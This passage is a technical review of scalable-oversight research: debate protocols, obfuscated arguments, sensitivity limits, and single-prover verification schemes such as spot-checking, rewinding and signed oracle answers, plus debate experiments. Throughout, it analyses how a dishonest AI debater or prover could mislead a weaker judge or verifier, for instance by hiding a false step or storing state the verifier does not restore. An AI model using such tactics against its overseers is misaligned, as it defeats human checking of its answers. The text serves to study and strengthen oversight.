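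This test requires Bob to make up hard questions together with their answers, and Alice must be unable to distinguish them from the real ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that this is not always possible. Their counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that in practice the only way to find an input that produces a given output is trial and error. When the puzzle is to reach a fixed output from a random starting string, making up a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one. It would be easy if Bob could choose the output, because he could scramble any solution and set the result as the target. Brown-Cohen and Irving could not say in general which problems allow such a test. They later took a different approach with Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025).

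### Doubly-efficient debate

Obfuscated arguments depend on steps that the honest debater cannot evaluate. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues proves what debate can do when there are no such steps. In its setting, everyone receives the same procedure in advance, and each step is either a mechanical operation or a question to the human oracle. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, so only the judge's questions take up people's time.

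A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less time and asks people very few questions. The honest debater must win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

For example, suppose the procedure takes as input four studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. A person judges whether each study is free of clear flaws. The procedure counts the studies that pass and outputs "yes" if there are at least three. Alice records the whole computation.

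| Line | Instruction | Alice's record | Correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge study 1 and update the total | pass, total 1 | pass, total 1 |
| 2 | Judge study 2 and update the total | fail, total 1 | fail, total 1 |
| 3 | Judge study 3 and update the total | pass, total 2 | pass, total 2 |
| 4 | Judge study 4 and update the total | pass, total 3 | fail, total 2 |
| 5 | Is the total at least 3? | yes | no |

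Bob runs the procedure himself, compares his record with Alice's, and objects to line 4. The judge asks a person about study 4, hears that it has a clear flaw, and rules against Alice. If she had written "fail, total 3" instead, the judge would have caught the bad addition without asking anyone. If Bob had objected to line 1, the person would have confirmed that study 1 passes, and Alice would have won.

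If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her lines is wrong, and the first line that differs from the correct record never follows from the lines before it. Bob can always find that line by running the procedure once. Even with 10,000 studies, the judge would ask at most one question.

The general theorem covers any procedure of T steps whose questions to people are at most l symbols long. The honest debater's time is of order T log T, the judge's is of order l log T, and the number of human judgments is constant. This version uses cross-examination and lets the judge look up single lines of Alice's record. Without these, the debaters can use the halving protocol from the PSPACE proof, which also needs a constant number of human judgments but takes the judge time of order S log T, where S is the amount of memory the procedure uses.

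### When human judges disagree

So far each question has had a single fixed human answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the case in which raters disagree, so the oracle answers "yes" with some probability. For each such question, Alice states the probability that a rater would find a flaw, say 75%. The debaters then use that probability to draw an answer at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two, subtracting 1 if the sum is 1 or more. If they pick 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so they record the answer as "flawed". Neither debater can bias the result as long as the other picks at random.

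Bob may stop the debate at any line where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many raters and compares their answers with her probability. If Bob never objects, the last line of the record decides the debate.

Alice could still shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and these shifts might add up. The theorem therefore depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the procedure is to such shifts. If no rater probability changes by more than ε, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than K × ε. The judge then needs on the order of K² human answers, and the honest debater needs time on the order of K²T log T. The correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repetition can raise this probability.

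The theorem doesn't save human effort when the procedure is sensitive. For example, a contract with 1,000 clauses might pass only if raters approve every one. If the chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9% per clause, the chance that the whole contract passes falls from 100% to about 37%. K is then at least 632 and K² is about 400,000, so asking raters about all 1,000 clauses would take less work. In general, the theorem saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

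The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 (about 20 million) answers to settle one objection. This number doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but it may still be too large to be practical. A tighter analysis could presumably lower it.

### Why people must be able to check the procedure

Alice may also propose her own plan with a step-by-step justification. The procedure everyone receives in advance is then to check each step of the plan and its justification, and to carry out the plan. The theorems still hold, and the honest debaters need only polynomial time once they have the plan, but the proof doesn't show how Alice would find a good one.

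In either case, a patient enough person could have checked the answer by reading the entire record. The proof depends on this, because Bob finds the mistake by running the agreed procedure and comparing the results. Without such a procedure, Alice could choose steps that Bob cannot evaluate. The theorem also assumes that the debaters predict human judgments accurately. It allows for random disagreement among raters, but not for questions that most of them get wrong.

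Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some AI reasoning may have no version humans can check. They reply that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so the human version should be at most polynomially longer. That could still be far too long, since if expanding an argument squares its length, a million machine steps become a trillion human steps. A model may also rely on a rule of thumb only because it worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that justifying such a rule in a debate could mean going back over the training data, and the model will have no record of how well the rule did on each part of it.

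## Debate protocols that require arguments to tolerate errors

Obfuscated arguments work because a single hidden error can make the whole conclusion false. Two recent protocols guard against them by accepting only arguments that can tolerate a few errors.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a protocol that they developed with Georgios Piliouras. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find her mistake. He only states how likely each sub-claim is to be true. A debate goes like this:

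1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability gives "yes" or "no", and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. A random draw settles whether it counts as true, and Bob may take the earlier draws into account.
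4. An agreed rule, such as "true if most sub-claims are true", turns the draws into a result for the main claim. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she considers wrong, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim.
6. After the last round, Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong. A person judges the remaining sub-claim, and she gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

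Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so a late gain can outweigh all earlier losses.

### Why the argument has to be stable

If Bob lies about the main claim, Alice can punish him only if the lie forces him to contradict himself or lie noticeably about some sub-claim. Whether it does depends on the rule that links the sub-claims to the main claim. Suppose the main claim is true exactly when all 100 sub-claims are true, and they all are. Bob can say that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is off by only one percentage point, but gives the main claim a 0% chance.

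Now suppose that the main claim needs only a majority of 99 sub-claims to be true, and again all are true. Bob has to say that at least 50 of them are false. If he is off by one percentage point on each, his expected number of false sub-claims is 0.99, so the probability that 50 or more are false is at most 0.99/50, or about 2%.

A decomposition has sensitivity ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the main claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. It is stable if ρ is low. In the examples, ρ is 100 for "all" and about 2 for "most".

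For example, suppose a decomposition has sensitivity 4 and a single round of sub-claims, so the stakes are 1/16 in step 1, 1/4 in step 4 and 1 in step 6. The correct answer is "yes", but Bob says 40%. If he then gives truthful probabilities for the sub-claims, the probability computed from them exceeds his 40% by 0.6, and Alice gains 0.6/4 = 0.15. If he makes the sub-claims agree with his 40%, he must be off by at least 0.6/4 = 0.15 on one of them, and Alice gains that much when the person judges it. Either gain is larger than her loss from his lie in step 1, which cut her expected reward by only 0.6/16, or less than 0.04.

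### What happens when Alice lies

Suppose Alice gives a false answer and supports it with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives her answer a 0% chance of being true and each step a 99.9% chance. These probabilities are consistent with each other because he is claiming that exactly one step is false. If Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so her average gain is zero.

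The proof extends this to every strategy Alice might use. Bob needs probabilities whose random draws Alice cannot distinguish from the correct answers. The construction starts with all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever a test built from Alice's strategy can tell the draws from the correct answers, the construction adjusts the probabilities so that the test no longer can. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left.

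The theorem applies to debates with d rounds of sub-claims and sensitivity at most ρ. If Alice can answer every sub-claim that comes up, being truthful earns her an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η, so she does best by answering correctly.

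Only the guarantee that the debate rewards true answers depends on stability. If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the debate may not reward her for giving it, but it still doesn't reward lying. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

### The costs of the 2025 protocol

The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice may still be wrong on some of them. The judge can't tell from the outcome of a single debate whether her answer was right.

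The theorem also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. Bob's reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, so he has no fixed strategy that works against every opponent. This suggests updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a Bob who has adapted to her.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the upper bound on how much more is very large. It includes factors of 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round, and 1/η², where η is the error. The first factor arises because the construction represents a probability for every combination of answers. With ten sub-claims per round, sensitivity 4 and three rounds, it is about a million. The error has to be below the 1/256 that an honest Alice can expect, so the second factor is at least 65,536.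 Multiplied together, they come to about 70 billion, though a cleverer Bob might need much less.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its construction can't be carried out in practice because each adjustment uses the correct answers. AISI's list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes finding natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time construction would work. It says that exponential time is probably necessary in general.

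Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving explained in the comments on the post that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people systematically rate unpleasant claims as improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses among them, so she can steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge. Bob must then choose between giving the true probability, which disagrees with the final verdict, and predicting the verdict, which may contradict his earlier estimates. Irving agreed that this is a big issue and pointed out that such a bias could make the answer wrong even if people checked every branch of the argument.

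### Objecting to a sensitive argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that removes the first two of these costs. Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. The debaters agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims and on a limit ρ for the sensitivity:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks the claim into sub-claims and answers each with "true" or "false". She loses at once if the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending.
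3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has written a social science paper and has to defend a statistical assumption. Suppose the assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do.

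If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are lies. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. With a very large number of papers, the lies make up at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all papers, and the probability is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. The sensitivity is the inverse of this probability, or 4.

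If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie can change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. The table shows how the sensitivity falls as her claimed majority grows.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that a random pick is a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
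| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Bob would object to the first three claims. He only needs to know how the result depends on the papers, not whether any paper is correct. In the debate behind the PSPACE theorem, by contrast, Bob had to recognise which half of a claim was false.

### Fractional block sensitivity

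For rules other than majority vote, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the result. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block still add up to at least 1. This smallest total is the sensitivity ρ. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

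Suppose the assumption also requires one particular clinical trial to be sound, and Alice says it is. The trial is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. Any 17 of the 66 papers form a block, so each paper needs a weight of 1/17. The weights total 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9, so Bob picks the trial about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time.

To prove that this works, suppose Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong. Reversing all her wrong answers to the sub-claims would give the right result, so the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

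The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how many entries of a long string a program has to look up. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a checker that looks up each entry with a set probability and rejects the string if any entry differs from what it expected. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that one can also define the measure by giving weights to the blocks instead of the entries. The measure is then the largest total weight the blocks can have when the blocks containing any one entry weigh at most 1 altogether. Both definitions give the same number. The weights on blocks describe how a liar can spread the risk, as Bob did above when he said that one of 100 true sub-claims was false.

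### How many debates it takes

When Bob picks a false sub-claim, Alice has to defend another false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. If she hasn't already lost after d rounds, the probability that she is still defending a falsehood is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the probability of catching her in a single debate is at least 1/64.

The debaters therefore repeat the debate. The probability that a dishonest Alice survives m debates is at most (63/64)ᵐ, which falls below 1% at m = 293. In general, the number of debates has to be a moderate multiple of ρᵈ. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, an exhaustive search would require a person to judge all 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom of the argument tree. With five rounds, getting below 1% takes about 4,700 debates, while an exhaustive search would cover 9.5 billion claims.

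An honest Alice wins every debate if she can answer all the sub-claims and keep every decomposition below the limit. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for her, and following the protocol is a dominant strategy for Bob, except for a small chance of failure. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

The protocol assumes that the person judging at the end is always right. If Alice has to win all 293 debates and the person wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, she will lose at least one debate about 95% of the time. Raising the limit ρ lets her use more kinds of argument, but it also increases the number of debates in which such an error can occur.

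The rule must also give the right answer whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. Most published papers can be wrong about a statistical assumption, and Alice might list only papers that support her argument. Li and colleagues rely on the agreed rule to handle such problems, and it may reject a decomposition that people can't easily recognise as valid.

### Why no protocol can do much better

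Li and colleagues also prove that about ρᵈ questions are necessary, even when Bob and the judge are treated as a single checker with unrestricted access to the whole tree of arguments. The checker can ask for human judgments about the claims at the bottom of the tree, choosing each question based on earlier answers.

In the case of 50 papers out of 99, if the checker reads five of the 50, at least one of them has at most a 10% chance of being read. If that paper is the only false one, the checker misses it at least 90% of the time. For a general rule with sensitivity ρ, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions. Each sub-claim in that block contains another such block, and so on down the tree. After d levels, this gives a set of claims at the bottom that would reverse the main answer if they were false but receives at most 1/ρᵈ of the questions.

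With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker that asks six questions detects the difference with probability at most 6/64, or about 9%. To be right 99% of the time in both situations, it needs at least 63 questions. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because this bound applies to each tree of arguments, not just the hardest one.

This lower bound is consistent with the doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the judge needs only a constant number of human answers. Bob has to predict the human answers throughout that protocol, and the lower bound counts his predictions as questions too. On a tree with q sub-claims per claim, the protocol takes him time of order qᵈ.

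The bound assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different. If 100 of them were the same, one answer would settle them all. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answers to others. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to relax this second assumption or exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. Shamir's method for avoiding the black-box assumption doesn't carry over to people. A weaker assumption about how people's answers are related might be enough, but nobody has found one yet.

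### Which real arguments are stable

A mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, so Alice would lose by presenting it even if every step were correct. Breaking the proof into three levels, with ten parts at each split, doesn't help, because 10³ is still 1,000. A program that works only if all of its functions are correct can fail because of one wrong line. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a huge block of code that is probably full of bugs, though even its author doesn't know where.

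Barnes praised the 2025 result but pointed out that it rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate. She said it doesn't solve her original examples. The stability requirement excludes both the proof behind a fast primality test and the obfuscated argument about the factors of an RSA number, but Barnes would like a protocol that accepts the proof and rejects the obfuscated argument.

Arguments from many separate observations tolerate errors better. Scientists who combine the results of several studies often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, an informal test of stability. Li and colleagues consider it natural to require stability wherever each step depends on fuzzy human judgment, since an argument that fails if any one of 100 such judgments is wrong deserves little trust.

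Brown-Cohen and Irving also show how to make some unstable arguments more stable by using independent evidence, a method that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and the evidence for each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all the steps are right is practically zero. With a majority vote among nine independent pieces of evidence for each step, a step goes wrong about once in 30,000 times, and the whole argument holds about 97% of the time.

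If the nine pieces all come from the same source, the vote adds nothing. AISI warns that an AI system could present many pieces of evidence that appear independent but aren't, and that different human judges tend to share biases. Even independent evidence protects only against scattered errors. A liar who can choose which evidence to falsify needs only five false pieces behind a single step, so the fractional block sensitivity of the enlarged argument is 1,800, higher than before.

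One can also make a single mistake show up in many places by rewriting the computation in terms of polynomials. Irving objects that Alice must then be able to answer questions about these polynomials, and she may have no idea what the answers are.

Most real arguments probably combine stable and unstable parts. AISI gives the example of a debater who first interprets a question and then presents several pieces of evidence. A mistake in the interpretation can invalidate everything that follows, even if the evidence itself may tolerate errors. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the unstable parts. AISI calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

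Nobody has measured how often a model that knows something can also give a stable argument for it. Barnes thinks her debaters in the physics trials might have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence. But she mentions that a model that has learned to translate without paired texts may have no compact argument for a particular translation. Jacob Pfau of AISI suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in a proof that only the debaters can see. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

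## Checking a single untrusted system without an opponent

Chen and colleagues want to avoid debate because it relies on two equally able systems, one of them truthful. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether to trust any of the available models. Both groups therefore look for ways to check a single prover whose work depends on an oracle, such as a human judge.

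### Why no method works for every computation

In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no single-prover method lets a verifier check every computation with an oracle while doing much less work than the computation itself. To see why, suppose a computation asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Suppose also that the answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, so no answer gives a clue about any other.

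A dishonest prover picks one of the 10,000 questions at random, reverses its answer, and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the reversed answer were true. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking that question. If it asks 100 questions, it finds the altered one at most 1% of the time and otherwise accepts the false claim.

Cryptography doesn't help, because the prover can cheat without breaking it. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that the 2025 theorem holds even if cheating provers are limited to polynomial time and the two sides may exchange many messages. The theorem doesn't apply to debate, because an honest opponent can point to the altered answer.

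The theorem concerns an oracle chosen at random. Human judgments are not random, so the theorem does not rule out methods that exploit some structure in the task. Relativising proofs exist for some whole classes of problems. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, 2026) shows that an ordinary computer can check any efficient quantum computation, relative to any classical oracle, by questioning several provers that cannot communicate with each other. It is still unknown whether one prover would be enough.

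### Spot-checking a robust computation

In protocols presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues restrict the computation instead of adding provers. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Only wrong answers count towards ε, even if an early one changes which questions come later.

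For example, a document might pass if people find most of its 10,000 passages clear. If they approve 6,000, it takes 1,000 wrong answers to change the verdict. But Chen and colleagues' definition requires robustness on every possible input. A majority vote does not meet it, because some document will get 5,001 approvals, and one wrong answer would then change the verdict. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input at hand.

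The simplest of the protocols uses cryptography:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which lets it reveal single entries later but not change them.
2. The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic protocol, that the record behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed output. This step doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers are already in the record.
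3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong too, because a robust computation gives the right output when fewer are wrong. With ε = 1%, a verifier that checks 200 answers misses every wrong one with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking 1,000 answers reduces this to about 0.004%. These probabilities are the same whether the computation has 10,000 questions or ten million.

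Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of the low sensitivity that their debate protocol requires. A computation that tolerates errors in 1% of answers has a sensitivity of at most about 100. But neither framework contains the other. Chen and colleagues' framework requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while the debaters can break up a claim as they go.

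### Why adaptive questions cause trouble

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, which could forge a cryptographic fingerprint. These protocols use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record. The verifier is guaranteed to reject with high probability only if the record differs in many places from every acceptable one. Such a proof assumes that the record was fixed in advance, but here the prover holds the record and could make up each entry after learning which ones the verifier wants.

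If no question depends on the answer to another, the remedy is simple. The verifier checks each revealed answer with the oracle, then uses an ordinary interactive proof to confirm that each revealed question is the one the computation sends to the oracle at that point. A prover that passes both checks has revealed entries of the true record.

This remedy fails when the questions are adaptive, meaning that some of them depend on earlier answers. Suppose a person first identifies which clauses of a contract concern liability, and question k of the second round is whether the kth liability clause is fair. Working out the second-round questions involves the oracle, so the ordinary proof no longer applies.

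A second proof of proximity would not be enough to show that the second-round questions follow from the first-round answers, because it tolerates a few wrong answers in the first round, and a single one can change the whole second round. For example, if the prover leaves out the first liability clause, every later clause moves up by one place. A prover that wants to hide the clause at entry 300 can therefore change its first-round answers slightly to put another clause there.

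Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of each round before the verifier asks for anything. Suppose the true record of a round is the list 4, 7, 1, 5 and the proof of proximity would tolerate one changed number. The prover could change the 7 to an 8 or the 1 to a 2, and either change raises the sum from 17 to 18. Multiplying each number by its position before adding distinguishes the two changes, giving 4 + 16 + 3 + 20 = 43 for the first and 4 + 14 + 6 + 20 = 44 for the second. At least one of the two sums differs between any two lists that each have at most one change, so once the prover has sent both sums, it can use only one list. To allow for r changes, the checksum needs 2r such sums.

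The checksum shows only that the prover chose the list in advance, not that the list is true. An ordinary proof covers the first-round questions, which depend only on the input. Once the first-round list is settled, it determines the second-round questions, and so on up to the output. The total number of wrong answers stays within the limit, so robustness guarantees the output.

### Oracles that are polynomials

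The other restriction is on the oracle rather than the computation. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, a finite number system in which one can add, multiply and divide. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. For example, a database with entries 3 at address 0 and 7 at address 1 becomes 3 + 4z, which also has a value at z = 5.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the ith question and F(i) is its answer. If every answer is right, F(z) equals the oracle's value at G(z) for every z. To test this, the verifier picks a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries the oracle once, at G(u), to check that the result is F(u). If any answer is wrong, F(z) and the oracle's value at G(z) are different polynomials in z, so they agree at very few of the possible points. With a million questions,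 an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, a record with a wrong answer passes with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

The oracle therefore has to answer at points that are not real questions. A lawyer can't do that, which is also why Shamir's method rules out a lawyer. A database operator could, although computing the extension at a random point from scratch requires reading the entire database.

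The table compares the protocols for ε = 1%. The figures for the two protocols that hold against any prover are based on a chance of error of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) and leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. The figures for adaptive questions are based on five rounds.

| Setting | Holds against | Growth in oracle questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
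| Robust, no adaptive questions | any prover | σ/ε, for error 2^(−σ) | 2,000 |
| Robust, adaptive questions in d rounds | any prover | σd/ε | 10,000 |
| Robust, adaptive questions, one run | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | 200 |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | constant | 1 |

If a computation involves ten million questions, having humans answer even 10,000 of them would save 99.9% of the human judgments. The verifier's own work shrinks much less in the first two protocols, because it includes a term εℓD, where ℓ is the number of questions and D is the length of the longest chain of gates in the Boolean circuit. With ten million questions, a chain of 100 gates and ε = 0.01, this term is also ten million.

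### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues reduce this work by relying on the verifier's control of the computer that runs the AI system. Once the record is complete, the verifier saves the model's state, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The model's second answer can't depend on the first question, because the verifier saved the state before asking it. Cross-examination in debate keeps copies of a debater consistent in a similar way.

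The saved state replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, so the guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power. In one run, the verifier asks the oracle (ln 6)/ε questions, or 180 when ε is 1%, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, such as a file on another machine.

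Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a classifier that guesses the digit from six randomly selected pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation queried the classifier on many such selections from one image and output whether most of the guesses matched a proposed digit. Typically, about 31% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result.

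Guan and colleagues increased the number of selections from 256 to about 67 million. The verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. The verifier needs so few questions because the computation is highly robust. By the rule that Guan and colleagues used, a computation that tolerates only 1% of wrong answers would need 2,828 questions.

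The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses, but not how useful it is for oversight. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the vote was clear, and they acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a majority from about as many random selections without any prover. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority. Their estimates also leave out the resources needed to save and restore the prover, although restoring a large language model means copying its state each time.

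### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues get around the impossibility theorem without relying on robustness. In their protocol, the oracle digitally signs each answer. The prover then shows cryptographically that the computation gives the claimed output and that every oracle answer it uses has a valid signature. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the proof can cover all the answers, and the prover would have to forge a signature to alter any of them.

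The signer has to be honest and keep the key secret. This suits a laboratory that signs its measurements or a trusted chip that runs a database. It is less useful for saving human effort, because the prover needs a real signature for every answer. In the other protocols, a model can predict what a person would say, and the verifier asks about only a few of them. With signatures, if a computation consults a physician 10,000 times, the physician has to sign 10,000 judgments.

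Signatures also allow the prover to keep its data private. For example, an employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records an AI system used to assess this. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, no protocol can offer such privacy for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier is allowed to run for longer than the computation itself.

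In a simplified version of the argument, a company claims to have a molecule that passes every one of a series of laboratory tests, whose results are random. A cheating company could pick any molecule and pretend that it passes. To catch this, the verifier must have that molecule tested, which requires knowing its structure. A protocol that catches cheats therefore also reveals an honest company's molecule.

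### Models trained to prove their answers

In all these protocols, the honest prover follows fixed instructions. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training a model to act as the prover. Their self-proving models give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. For example, a model might claim that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 and add that 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that the subtraction is correct and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53.

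According to Chen and colleagues, self-proving models keep the usual soundness condition but relax completeness, so the model has to succeed only on average over a distribution of questions. If training goes badly, the model will fail to prove some correct answers, but the verifier will still reject false ones. The method applies to computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most tasks that depend on human judgment.

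In prover-verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, a verifier network learns to judge answers while a prover network learns to convince it. The verifier's reliability depends on how well training exposed its weaknesses, and a stronger prover might later find an argument that fools it. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day continued this line of work in 2025.

Li and colleagues distinguish these attempts to verify answers from work that uses the same techniques to make models easier to understand. Their second group includes a 2024 paper by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues on making language models' written solutions more legible, and the Merlin-Arthur classifiers of Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues (2022). Merlin and Arthur are the traditional names for the prover and the verifier in the complexity class MA. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, Merlin selects some features of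 the input, such as a few pixels, and Arthur has to classify the input from those features alone.

Nobody has yet tested the 2026 protocols for computations with oracles using a trained model as the prover. Chen and colleagues did not implement theirs, and the prover in the MNIST experiment was an ordinary program. The protocols by Chen and colleagues also need a written description of the whole computation, including which questions to ask, and they leave open how to check a task for which nobody can write one. A verifier trained on labelled examples doesn't need this description, but people then have to supply correct labels for a task they may not know how to do.

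## Debate between real language models

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play as well as possible. Experiments can test whether training produces such debaters, and whether a weaker judge then reaches better verdicts.

### From pixels to hidden stories

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, as Quanta Magazine explains, so Irving and colleagues tried their idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that guessed the digit from a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters were untrained and chose pixels by searching through possible continuations of the debate. They could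 reveal only real pixels, whereas a debater using ordinary language can invent evidence.

Later studies used multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used people as debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who defended a wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

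Zachary Kenton and colleagues then let the judge see everything the debaters saw, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and found mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding the right passage rather than from checking arguments. The mixed results are more relevant to the theorems, which concern a judge who has the question but lacks the computing power to answer it.

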